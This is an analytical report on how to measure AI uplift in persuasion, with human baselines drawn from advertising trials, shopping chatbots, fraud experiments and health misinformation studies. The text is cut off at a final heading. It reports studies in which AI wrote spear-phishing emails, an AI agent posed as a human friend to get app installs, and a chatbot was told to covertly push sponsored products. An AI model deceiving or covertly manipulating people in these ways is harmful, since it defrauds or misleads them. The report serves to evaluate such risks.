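Randomised experiments avoid the problem of local demand, but individual spending varies so much that even very large experiments give imprecise estimates. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online experiments with major American retailers and brokerages, which had spent $2.8 million on the advertisements. They calculated the return on investment, meaning the profit from extra sales minus the cost of the campaign, as a percentage of that cost. A return of −100%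 means the advertisements produced no extra sales, and 0% means they broke even. The median 95% confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide.

An earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), gives figures for each campaign. In 2007, one retailer spent $128,750 on a two-week campaign that reached 814,052 people, with another 300,000 assigned to the control group. That is about 16 cents a person, so with a 50% margin the retailer needed about 32 cents of extra sales from each to break even. Sales averaged $9.49 a person but varied widely, with a standard deviation of $94.28, because few people buy in any two-week period and those who do may spend a lot. The 95% interval for extra sales extended 38 cents either side of the estimate, more than the 32 cents needed to break even.

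The interval for the return on investment extended about 120 percentage points on either side of the estimate. If the estimate had been exactly break-even, the retailer could not have ruled out that its advertisements sold nothing, or that they earned back more than twice their cost. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even.

Comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't is far worse. Lewis and Rao give an example in which one extra buyer in 6,000 pays for the campaign. If the targeted people were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy, that difference would be 600 times the advertisement's effect. Lewis and Rao quote the president of comScore, a company that sells data to advertisers and publishers, who recommended this kind of comparison and reported a 300% improvement from it. Lewis and Rao also had ties to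 the industry. They did much of the work at Yahoo, which ran the retailers' campaigns, and had moved to Google and Microsoft by 2013, though their result hardly makes any of these companies look good.

AI uplift is even harder to measure, because it is the difference between two small effects. If a human-made advertisement adds 35 cents of sales per person and an AI-made one adds 42, detecting the 7-cent difference takes about 25 times as many people as detecting the 35-cent effect. This is probably why most tests of AI-made advertisements measure clicks instead of sales.

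### What an agency contributes

An agency makes the advertisement, chooses who should see it and buys their attention, often at a bulk discount. A poor return can come from a dull advertisement, the wrong audience or overpriced airtime. The contributions multiply:

extra buyers = people reached × share who might buy × share of those whom the advertisement persuades

In an invented example, an agency spends a client's $100,000 on advertising at 10 cents a person. It reaches a million people, of whom 5% might buy, and its advertisement persuades 2% of those, which makes 1,000 extra buyers. The client then replaces the agency with an AI system whose advertisements persuade 2.4%. Without the agency's discount, the client pays 12.5 cents a person and reaches 800,000 people. Without the agency's targeting, only 4% of them might buy, so the client gains 768 extra buyers. The AI's advertisements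 are a fifth more persuasive than the agency's, but the client makes fewer sales. If the client had kept the agency and used the AI only to make the advertisement, it would have gained 1,200 extra buyers.

A test of creative work should therefore hold the audience and the price of reaching it constant. This is hard on online platforms, because their algorithms determine who sees each advertisement and may show one to a more receptive audience than another. For this reason, *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), which ran 2,000 advertisements in 400 campaigns, describes its effects as conditional on the platform's algorithm. That condition is acceptable to an advertiser who will use the same platform, but it is a problem for an evaluator who wants to know how persuasive the model is, because the algorithm may account for some of the measured effect.

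### AI-made against human-made advertisements

The largest comparison uses data from Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news sites such as NBC News. In July 2023, Taboola released a free tool that generates images and captions. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) matched advertisements with AI-generated and human-made images that the same advertiser had launched on the same day, for the same product and leading to the same web page. The matched sets contained 4,633 advertisements from 202 advertisers. People clicked on 0.76% of the AI images shown and 0.65% of the human-made ones, but this difference disappeared when the researchers compared advertisements only within each matched set. The matched estimate is compatible with anything from about 19% fewer clicks for AI images to 6% more.

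AI images beat human-made ones when they didn't look like AI, and raters took more than 45% of the AI images for human work. But nobody randomised how artificial an image looked, so better images may have looked more human.

The human baseline here was whatever picture the advertiser had uploaded. Slides from a later presentation of the study by Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues show matched images under captions such as "Unsold Gazebos Are Selling Almost For Nothing!" Many of these advertisers may never have hired an agency. Taboola also has an interest in the result, since it supplied the data and promotes the tool. A study described by TUM School of Management (2024) used a cleaner design, giving AI models and commissioned freelancers the same brief.

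AI-generated pictures beat a professional designer's in a live Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company. Daviet and Nishimura, in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, combined an image generator with models that predicted which pictures would attract clicks and suit the brand. The system's pictures had an average click rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for the designer's, according to *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. AI images chosen only for their looks reached 0.78%, so much of the lead seems to come from searching for pictures that perform well, which an agency can also do by testing its drafts. Eighteen months later, the AI pictures had a click rate of 3.38%, compared with 3.24% for the company's current human-designed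 campaign. The AI's lead had shrunk from about 50% to 4%, though the human competitor and the season had both changed.

NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes a study in which Hyesoo Lee, Anindya Ghose and two colleagues compared experts' ads with AI-edited versions of them and with ads AI made from scratch. The ads made from scratch did best, with up to 19% more clicks in the field. But telling viewers about the AI's involvement cut the click rate by about 31.5%, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. A drop that size would more than cancel the 19% gain, so an advertiser that has to label its ads could lose clicks by switching to AI.

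The gain is harder to find when AI assists people instead of replacing them. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) ran advertisements on the social network X that people had made with either an AI partner or another person. After 4.9 million impressions and 7,546 clicks, the two kinds showed no clear difference in clicks, cost per click or viewing time. An AI judge had predicted more clicks for the human–AI teams' advertisements, so automated ratings are no safer than human ratings as a substitute for measured behaviour. Results for written copy also show little difference. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people choosing between advertisements picked AI-written ones 51.1% of the time, but this was a forced-choice study, not a field test.

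There is less evidence on purchases. Conversion rates on Taboola stayed stable, according to the trade publication BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns*. A conversion rate is the share of people who click and then do what the advertiser wants, such as buying. It doesn't measure how many of them would have bought anyway, which Lewis and Rao found very hard to measure.

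The saving on production is clearer. Exner and colleagues describe AI images as orders of magnitude cheaper than human-made ones. This saving matters most to a small business that would otherwise pay a designer, and much less to a brand that spends $10 million a year on airtime.

For a first estimate, it seems reasonable to assume that AI images attract 1 to 1.2 times as many clicks as professional ones, and to reserve the ratio of 1.5 for systems tuned on field results. The Taboola images came from Stable Diffusion 2, an old model, so the lower figure may already be out of date.

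### Persuasion by a shopping chatbot

A chatbot that recommends products can influence a purchase without showing an advertisement. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. Others talked with one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, under different instructions.

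Without any promotion, people should choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Salvi and colleagues call the share who chose a sponsored book the "persuasion rate". The last column below uses the earlier definition instead, treating that 20% as the share who needed no persuading.

| Promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 3% |
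| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 52% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 44% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 26% |

Moving from search to a neutral chatbot made no clear difference. Nearly all of the 38.8-point gap between the search page and the persuasive chatbot therefore comes from the instruction to persuade rather than the conversational format. Labels reduced the effect by 5.7 points, though this could be due to chance. Only 22.3% of people who talked with the openly persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias.

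The stakes were low, since participants could swap their book for $1, and about two thirds did so even though the books cost $7.40 on average. The share who kept their book did not clearly differ between the groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbot had truly convinced people, but someone who would rather have a dollar than the book has little reason to resist a recommendation. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. eBay, which has an interest in AI shopping, had awarded Horta Ribeiro a research grant, but the researchers used none of the money for this study and eBay had no role in it.

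The search page covered only one part of an advertising agency's work, buying a prominent position. Nobody wrote new copy or matched the books to likely readers. The position had little effect, since 22.4% is not clearly above chance. Unlike an agency, the chatbot also described the competing products. Its success was most strongly associated with adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. A closer human comparison would be a bookseller on commission who chats with customers about the same catalogue and is free to talk down the books that earn no commission.

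## The baseline for consumer fraud

A fraudster needs people to do something, such as click a link, reveal a password or send money, so the outcome to measure is compliance or money lost rather than a shift on an attitude scale. The control is simple because almost nobody sends savings to a stranger unprompted. Since the share who would have acted anyway is close to zero, the persuasion rate is roughly the share of people reached who comply.

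Financial losses are harder to measure than compliance because a few victims account for most of the money. Suppose a scam takes $500 from each of 95 people and $200,000 from each of another five. Those five account for 95% of the total. Ten more $500 victims would raise the total by half a percent, while one more $200,000 victim would raise it by 19%.

Real losses are similarly uneven across types of fraud. The figures below come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The last column gives the average loss per complaint.

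| Type of fraud | Complaints in 2025 | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Technical support fraud | 47,794 | $2.1 billion | $44,700 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,500 |

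Phishing made up 19% of all complaints and 1% of losses, while investment fraud made up 7% of complaints and 41% of losses. An AI system that only improved phishing emails could create many more victims but barely change total losses, unless stolen passwords led to larger crimes.

### From contact to loss

The total loss from a scam is a product of five quantities:

total loss = people contacted × share who respond × share of those who stay engaged × share of those who pay × average loss per payment

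The best measurements of the early steps of a scam run by a human come from an experiment that imitated one. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) invented a US government agency and had a live agent phone 644 people about supposed suspicious activity on their retirement benefits. The researchers also sent letters, and emails where they had an address. The participants, whose average age was nearly 86, belonged to a long-running study of ageing in the Chicago area.

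Of the 644 people contacted, 203 answered the phone or called the agency themselves. Of those, 97 were sceptical and gave no information, while 106 went along with the agent. Those 106 were 16.4% of everyone contacted, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 19%. About 12% of everyone contacted gave personal information. The experiment stopped there, so the last two rows below are invented.

| Step | Rate | Result for 10,000 people contacted |
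|---|---|---|
| Answers or calls back | 31.5% | 3,150 people |
| Goes along with the agent | 52% of those | 1,650 people |
| Gives personal information | 73% of those | 1,200 people |
| Sends money (invented) | 5% of those | 60 people |
| Average loss per payment (invented) | $10,000 | $600,000 |

The scam takes an average of $60 per person contacted, although 9,940 of the 10,000 people lose nothing. Because the success rates at each step multiply, modest gains at every step combine into a large one. An AI caller that did 10% better at each of the four steps before the loss would take 46% more money (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.46).

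However, a gain at one step may partly disappear at the next. People who stay on the line only because the caller is unusually good are probably warier than those who would have stayed anyway, so a smaller share of them will pay. An evaluator who measures responses and assumes the later rates stay the same will tend to overstate the uplift.

The agents made their calls in late 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so this baseline doesn't include AI. It may understate how often real fraudsters succeed, since Yu and colleagues used a made-up agency's name and criminals use real ones. They based their rates on phone calls alone because fraudsters reach older adults most often and most effectively by phone, and many participants had no valid email address on file or little internet access. The rates therefore leave out anyone who responded only through the agency's website, which had 246 visits,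 though Yu and colleagues could identify only 20 of the visitors.

The baseline applies to phone calls from a live person, so an evaluator testing a written chatbot cannot use it. Of the 223 participants who received the emails, 143 opened them and 8 (3.6% of the 223) clicked the link. That click rate isn't a baseline for email alone, because the same people were also getting letters and calls about the same story.

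### Official losses and what they leave out

Consumers filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and put their losses at $15.9 billion, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. About half of the money went to investment scams. The FBI's total for the year was $20.9 billion, but it includes crimes against businesses, such as $3 billion lost through compromised business email. The FTC's database also includes reports from the FBI, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice.

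The FTC cites a finding that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. The FTC estimates that the true cost of fraud in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion, nearly 16 times the amount reported. *The Scam Economy*, a report by the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, instead multiplies the FBI's figure by 7.1, which gives $148.2 billion for 2025.

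Older adults reported losing $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, but the FTC estimates that they actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. The estimate therefore depends more on the correction for under-reporting than on the reports themselves. That correction is hard to choose because people who lose a fortune probably complain more often than people who lose $50. Scaling up the reported losses in proportion to the number of missing victims would then overstate the total. An agreed national figure also seems unlikely soon. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended a government-wide estimate of scams, and the FBI disagreed.

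The average loss per victim is uncertain too. The FTC puts the average individual loss in investment scams at over $10,000, far below the FBI's $118,500 per complaint. A median would explain much of the gap if that is what the FTC reports, because very large losses raise a mean much more than a median. An evaluator needs the mean to estimate total losses, even though few victims lose close to that amount.

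Better totals would still not provide a baseline for persuasion, because they count successful frauds but not the number of people contacted. The FTC reports that 38% of people who reported a fraud in 2024 had lost money, up from 27% in 2023. That percentage can't be used as the rate for the payment step in the chain, because it covers only people who chose to file a report, and losing money is a strong reason to file one.

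The loss figures also mix human work with AI. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints as AI-related in 2025, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the total. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, analysts applied this label only when the person complaining had mentioned AI. Many victims wouldn't have known AI was involved, so the figure probably understates how often criminals used it. But some of the scams counted would have worked just as well without AI, so the figure isn't a lower bound on uplift.

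The trend in losses doesn't show how much AI contributed either. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared, and then to $20.9 billion in 2025. They grew by about 57% a year before chatbots were widely available and by about 27% a year afterwards. This makes it hard to attribute the recent rise to AI just because the two coincided. AI may still have made a difference, since other things also changed over those years, including the pandemic.

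### Phishing emails written by people and by AI

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away information, and spear phishing tailors the email to its recipient. Many employers send their own staff harmless imitations of these emails and record who clicks. The tests arrive in ordinary inboxes, and the results include everyone contacted, unlike complaint data. But the click rate depends on the email as much as on the staff, so it is of little use as a baseline unless the email is available too.

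*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) shows how wide the range can be. The researchers randomly assigned 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, to receive one of four kinds of email. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the AI emails using public information that an AI tool had gathered about each person. The intervals below are approximate and assume 25 people in each group.

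| Email | Clicked the link | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 12% | 4% to 30% |
| Written by human experts | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Written by AI alone | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Written by AI and checked by a person | 56% | 37% to 73% |

Heiding and colleagues call the group that received ordinary phishing their control and report that the AI did 350% better. That group was also phished, so it is a second, weaker comparator. The study measured no uplift from AI over the experts.

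Equal percentages in groups this small are weak evidence that AI and experts are equally good. The interval for the difference between them extends about 28 points on either side of zero. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a large effect, and it was big enough to distinguish 12% from 54%. They would have needed about 375 people in each of the AI and expert groups to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between them.

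The experts also did less than they could have. They wrote one email about interdisciplinary research, suited to any student or researcher, and everyone in their group received it, whereas the AI wrote a separate email to each person. The researchers did the AI's research and writing by hand for four people, which took about 34 minutes per person. An expert who spent that long on every recipient might have done better than 54%. The AI's uplift in skill would then be negative, though the AI did the same work for about four cents an email.

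Having a person check the AI's emails made little visible difference. The checkers changed the text of 48% of them, usually by one or a few words. According to Heiding and colleagues, studies a year earlier had found that AI needed this kind of help to match experts.

All four rates may overstate how often strangers would click, because participants had agreed to receive marketing emails and had stated their field of work. But only 60 of the 101 claimed their reward within a week or clicked the link, so some may never have looked at their inbox, which would make the rates too low. Neither problem obviously favours the AI. The researchers recorded only clicks, so the results don't show how many people would have gone on to type in a password.

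Some more recent work has used ratings instead of measuring behaviour. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people how suspicious AI-written emails and real spear-phishing emails looked, because testing the emails on their intended targets raised serious ethical concerns. Besides the usual weakness of ratings, this design has a problem with its human baseline. Criminals had written the real emails for other recipients, so people in the study might find them suspicious simply because they were irrelevant. A fairer baseline would be a new email written by an expert for the person rating it.

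### Romance scams and the people who run them

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends or courts the victim online for weeks, then steers them towards a fake investment. Much of the work is text conversation, so it is an obvious candidate for automation. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI attributes most of it to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour.

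For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around these compounds, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% found victims and built their trust, often handling dozens of conversations at once. The other 13% included managers, technical staff and the senior specialists who take over to get the money. Interviews are a good source on how compounds divide their work, but they don't reliably measure what share of conversations ends in a payment.

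Chatbots are already part of this work. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish text and draft replies. None described a fully automated scam. The main reason they gave was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long experiment comparing an AI agent with human operators. Each participant exchanged platonic messages with two partners, one a person and the other an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and believed that both were human. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, out of 32 enrolled, 46% installed the app the AI recommended and 18% installed the one the human recommended. Participants also scored the AI higher on an average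 of several trust questionnaires (p = 0.007).

The difference in compliance is less certain than it looks, because the percentages correspond to about 10 and 4 people out of 22. The uncertainty also depends on how many people complied with both partners. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, the AI's 27-point lead has a rough 95% interval of 9 to 46 points, and an exact test gives p = 0.03. If none of them did, the interval is −4 to 59 points and p is about 0.18. If one, two or three of them did, p is also above the usual 0.05 threshold.

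The two requests also differed, because the human recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with its own explanation. Some participants may have preferred one app to the other. Swapping the apps for half the participants would have separated the effect of the app from the effect of the partner.

The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who chatted with participants as part of their regular work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that the recruits lacked a real scammer's months of practice and the desperation of forced labour, and probably performed worse because of it. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and several praised it as attentive and caring. Some of that could be because the human partners were bored or busy. The study therefore gives a plausible estimate of AI uplift for a newcomer to fraud, but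 the estimate is probably too high for a scam compound.

The AI's lead after a week contrasts with the quiz by Liu and colleagues, in which Claude's advantage over humans shrank from question to question. Quiz takers had reason to distrust Claude after seeing it argue for wrong answers, whereas a friendly correspondent makes few claims that can be checked. But a real romance scam can last for months. The experiment also required participants to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so it can't show whether an AI would hold the attention of someone free to stop replying, which the early steps of the chain depend on.

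### Better fraudsters or cheaper ones

AI can increase losses by taking more from each person contacted or by contacting more people. The uplift in money splits into those two parts:

uplift = old contacts × (loss per contact with AI − loss per contact without it) + extra contacts × loss per contact with AI

The first part is skill and the second is mostly cheaper labour. Without AI, the invented gang contacts 10,000 people and gets an average of $60 from each. With AI, it contacts 50,000 and gets an average of $50. The skill part is 10,000 × −$10, a loss of $100,000, and the labour part is 40,000 × $50, a gain of $2 million. The AI would lose a head-to-head contest with the human fraudsters, even though the gang takes $1.9 million more by using it.

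To measure skill, an evaluator needs trained human operators who work on the same kind of target as the AI, with the same number of contacts and enough time to do their best. The studies by Heiding and colleagues and by Gressel and colleagues approximate this, though their human comparators fall short in different ways. To measure the effect of cheaper labour, an evaluator needs to use a whole human operation with a fixed budget as the comparator and measure its total takings. For the extra people that cheaper labour makes it possible to target, the human baseline is zero, provided that no other fraudster would have reached them.

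That condition can fail in fraud, because many gangs pursue the same people and each victim can lose their savings only once. The FTC (2026) notes that in some of the costliest impersonation scams, the loss is often limited only by how much money the victim can access. If an AI-run scam empties an account that another gang would have emptied a month later, the gang's uplift is the whole amount, but the total harm to the public barely increases.

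How much of the uplift comes from skill and how much from labour depends on who is using the system. A lone fraudster cannot keep up hundreds of friendly conversations for weeks, so nearly all of their uplift comes from labour. A compound that pays its workers little or nothing gains less from replacing them, until police raids make large workforces too risky or models become cheaper than forced labour. It may gain more from translation, which lets the same workers approach victims in languages they don't speak.

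The compounds already use ChatGPT, so a new autonomous agent there should be compared with a worker who has a chatbot. The insiders also said that only the most skilled people handle the final demand for money. If that continues, AI that converses better would bring these specialists more victims without changing how much they take from each one, unless the specialists run out of time to deal with them all.

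### Where ethics stops the measurement

Researchers can't take strangers' savings, hire working criminals as the human comparator, or carry on a false romance for months with someone who is lonely. Each of the experiments above therefore ends with a harmless substitute for payment, such as a click, a piece of personal information or a free app.

Even these substitutes require deception. Yu and colleagues did not ask for extra consent because a warning would have spoiled the experiment, and the pandemic then disrupted the meetings where they had planned to explain it. Heiding and colleagues told participants to expect marketing emails and revealed the real purpose afterwards. Gressel and colleagues screened participants for distress, had staff review the chats twice a day and explained the deception at the end of the week. Safeguards like these protect participants but also tend to exclude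 the people fraudsters look for.

Experiments measure the steps up to compliance and complaint data measure the money lost, but nobody has followed the same people through both, so evaluators have to assume what share of the people who comply go on to pay. If an evaluator thinks that share could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, the estimated loss and the uplift in dollars both vary tenfold. The ratio of AI losses to human losses doesn't change, as long as the share who pay and the average payment are the same for both. In the romance experiment, where 46% complied with the AI and 18% with the human, that ratio would be about 2.5, but someone who will install a free app for an AI friend may still refuse to send it money.

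## The baseline for health misinformation

The people who spread false health claims are usually activists, influencers, television hosts and sellers of remedies rather than hired persuaders. Many have followers who already trust them and hear from them every week. The human baseline therefore depends heavily on the size of their audience and how long it has followed them, as well as on how well they argue.

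Andrew Wakefield is probably the best-documented case of health misinformation. In 1998 the British gastroenterologist and his colleagues published a paper on 12 children in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, suggesting a link between autism and the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The journal retracted it in 2010. By then, according to the review *Vaccine Hesitancy*, large studies had found no such link, and an inquiry had found that lawyers for parents suing vaccine manufacturers had paid for some of his research. Wakefield had a medical title, a famous journal and years of headlines, so his influence didn't depend on unusually persuasive prose. *Parents' champions vs. vested interests*, a study of whom British parents believed about MMR, cites earlier research in which the health department's reassurances failed to convince parents.

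An evaluator who compared the AI with a crowd worker's vaccine post would leave out nearly all of this. The AI would probably be more persuasive than the post, but that would be weak evidence about whether it adds anything to what someone in Wakefield's position could do without it.

### What a few false posts do

The standard experiment shows people misinformation that is already circulating. In September 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available to the public, Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues asked people in Britain and the United States whether they would take one (*Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent*, 2021). They then randomly assigned them to see either false posts or factual information about the vaccines. At the start, 54.1% of British respondents and 42.5% of Americans said they would "definitely" accept a vaccine, according to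 a summary by the University of Washington. Among these people, the misinformation lowered intent by 6.2 percentage points in Britain (95% interval 3.9 to 8.5) and 6.4 in the United States (4.0 to 8.8). The researchers also found larger declines with misinformation that sounded scientific.

The comparison group read accurate vaccine information, which may itself have raised intent, so the drop relative to a neutral control could be smaller. Participants also saw five posts in one sitting, and Heidi Larson, one of the researchers, concedes in Imperial College London's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine* that the study can't replicate a real social media platform. The American Psychological Association reviewed this and similar experiments in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* and concluded that the average effect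 of misinformation on intentions is small.

### Multiplying the effect by the views

A small effect per person can still matter if enough people see the message. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated the total effect by adding up, for every story about vaccines:

average change per user = sum of (effect of one view × number of views) / number of users

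Researchers measured the effect of viewing vaccine content in experiments with 18,725 people in total. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine links that circulated on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, when the site had about 233 million American users.

The links received 2.7 billion views, according to MIT Sloan's press release (2024). Only 0.3% of those, about 8.1 million, were views of stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false or misleading. The researchers estimated that unflagged stories that encouraged doubt about vaccines did 46 times as much damage to vaccination intentions as the flagged ones. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* puts the effect of the unflagged stories at a 2.3-point drop in vaccination intentions per user, which implies a drop of about 0.05 points (2.3 / 46) from the flagged ones.

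A loss of 0.05 points across 233 million users totals 11.7 million points, or about 1.4 points for each of the 8.1 million views of flagged posts. That is a fairly strong effect for one post, but few users saw a flagged post. A single unflagged *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination reached more than 50 million people, according to CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance much more than outright lies did*. The table assumes, for illustration, that a view of this story had about a third of the effect of a view of a flagged post.

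| Content | Views | Change per view | Change averaged over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged stories | 8.1 million | −1.4 points | −0.05 points |
| The *Tribune* story | 50 million | −0.5 points (assumed) | −0.11 points |

On that assumption, one accurate news story lowered intentions twice as much as all the flagged misinformation combined. Even if each view had lowered intentions by only 0.23 points, the story's total effect would have equaled that of the flagged misinformation.

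The story's facts were right, but a reader could easily conclude that the vaccine had killed the doctor. The best predictor of a story's effect was how strongly it implied that vaccines were a health risk, according to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*. An evaluation that tests only whether a model can write convincing falsehoods will therefore miss accurate but misleading content, which is more damaging. If an AI system had rewritten every flagged story to be twice as persuasive and the number of views had stayed the same, intentions to vaccinate would have fallen by another 0.05 points per user, a fiftieth of the drop caused by the unflagged stories.

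The ratio of 46 is more reliable than the total of 2.3 points. The calculation assumes that a link in someone's feed has the same effect as a story shown to them in a survey, and that the effects of repeated views add up. If people scrolled past half of the links without reading them, the total would halve, but the ratio would stay the same as long as they ignored both kinds of story equally often. Converting intentions into vaccinations requires another guess. A loss of 2.3 points among 233 million users would mean about 5.4 million fewer vaccinations if everyone acted on their stated intention. Penn Engineering gives a rough estimate of 3 million people, which implies that a little over half would.

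### When doubt changes what people do

Wakefield's paper affected behaviour differently in Britain and the United States. No useful American polls on MMR exist from before 1998, so Motta and Stecula (2021), in *Quantifying the effect of Wakefield et al. (1998) on skepticism*, counted reports of suspected injuries from the vaccine in a government database. These rose by about 70 a month after the paper appeared (95% interval 52 to 89), from a base of under 2,000 a year. Reports about another childhood vaccine, which Wakefield had not mentioned, showed no clear increase, so a general change in reporting habits is an unlikely explanation. However, doctors file these reports in consultation with parents, and the news coverage may have made doctors more alert rather than parents more worried. Earlier research that Motta and Stecula cite found only a small and short-lived rise in American children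 going without MMR.

In Britain, MMR coverage exceeded 90% in the early 1990s. It fell to about 81% in 2003–4 and did not return to 90% until 2011, according to *MMR Vaccine Attitude and Uptake Research in the United Kingdom*. In some areas coverage fell as low as 58%, and outbreaks of measles and mumps followed.

Part of the difference may come from the rules, since American parents who refuse a vaccine may need a formal exemption, whereas a British parent only had to miss an appointment. The loss of about ten points in uptake is far larger than any effect in the experiments, but it came after five years of national news coverage, and there was no comparison group. It is a reasonable upper figure for a human campaign that gets wide media coverage, but it would be far too high as a baseline for one activist with a website.

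Evidence from television is better controlled. Early in 2020, two Fox News opinion hosts took opposite lines on the coronavirus: Tucker Carlson warned about it while Sean Hannity played it down. *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022), a later version of a 2020 study, found that the two audiences differed starkly in how they adopted precautions. Areas that watched relatively more of Hannity's programme also had more COVID-19 cases and deaths. Because both hosts worked for the same network, their viewers were more alike than, say, those of Fox and CNN. But viewers chose which host to watch, so the two audiences could still have differed in other ways.

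Bursztyn and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people across the political spectrum chose opinion programmes over straight news, even when they could earn a large reward for learning the facts. This suggests that familiar hosts start with an advantage, because people choose to listen to them. Experiments that pay participants to talk with a chatbot remove that advantage.

### Public-health messages as the human baseline

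A health agency, by contrast, wants to know whether AI would persuade more people to accept a vaccine than the agency's existing materials do. Researchers can test this directly because telling participants the truth about vaccines is ethical.

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children were eligible for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes several cancers, but had not had it as far as the parents knew. Some parents spent at least three minutes either reading their own government's information page or chatting with GPT-4o, which replied in its usual style or was limited to three sentences per message. A control group received no message. Parents then rated how likely they were to vaccinate the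 child within a year, from 0 to 100. The table shows the average shift relative to the control group.

| Message | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government information page | 13.5 points | 6.1 points | 5.9 points |
| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 points | 3.3 points | 3.7 points |
| Chatbot, short replies | 8.4 points | 3.8 points | 3.0 points |

The immediate uplift was −1.4 points for the usual chatbot, which could be due to chance, and −5.1 for the one with short replies (95% interval −9.4 to −0.7). The AI also had two advantages: the researchers had told it each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, and parents spent 69 seconds longer with the usual chatbot than with the information page.

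Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the government materials, but not the chatbots, had a lasting effect, but the evidence for a difference in durability is weaker than this suggests. After 45 days, the usual chatbot's effect narrowly missed statistical significance (interval −0.05 to 7.46), and the difference between its effect and the information page's could easily be due to chance.

In the two chatbot groups, 39 and 33 parents opened the survey but left before rating their intention, compared with 9 in the group that read the information page. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically. For an agency, though, a message that more people abandon is worse, even if it works equally well on those who stay.

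Sehgal and colleagues describe two other HPV trials that look more favourable to AI. In an American trial, a GPT-4 chatbot raised parents' intentions to vaccinate more than a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot, and the researchers measured the effect in the same sitting. In a trial in Chinese schools, parents who had access to a chatbot for two weeks were substantially more likely to book or obtain the vaccination. This result is more impressive because it concerns behaviour, but the comparison was with no intervention, so the trial measured the chatbot's total effect rather than its uplift over human messaging. None of the three trials compared AI with a doctor or nurse. A clinician who knows the family might well be more persuasive than a web page.

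### Stated intention and actual vaccination

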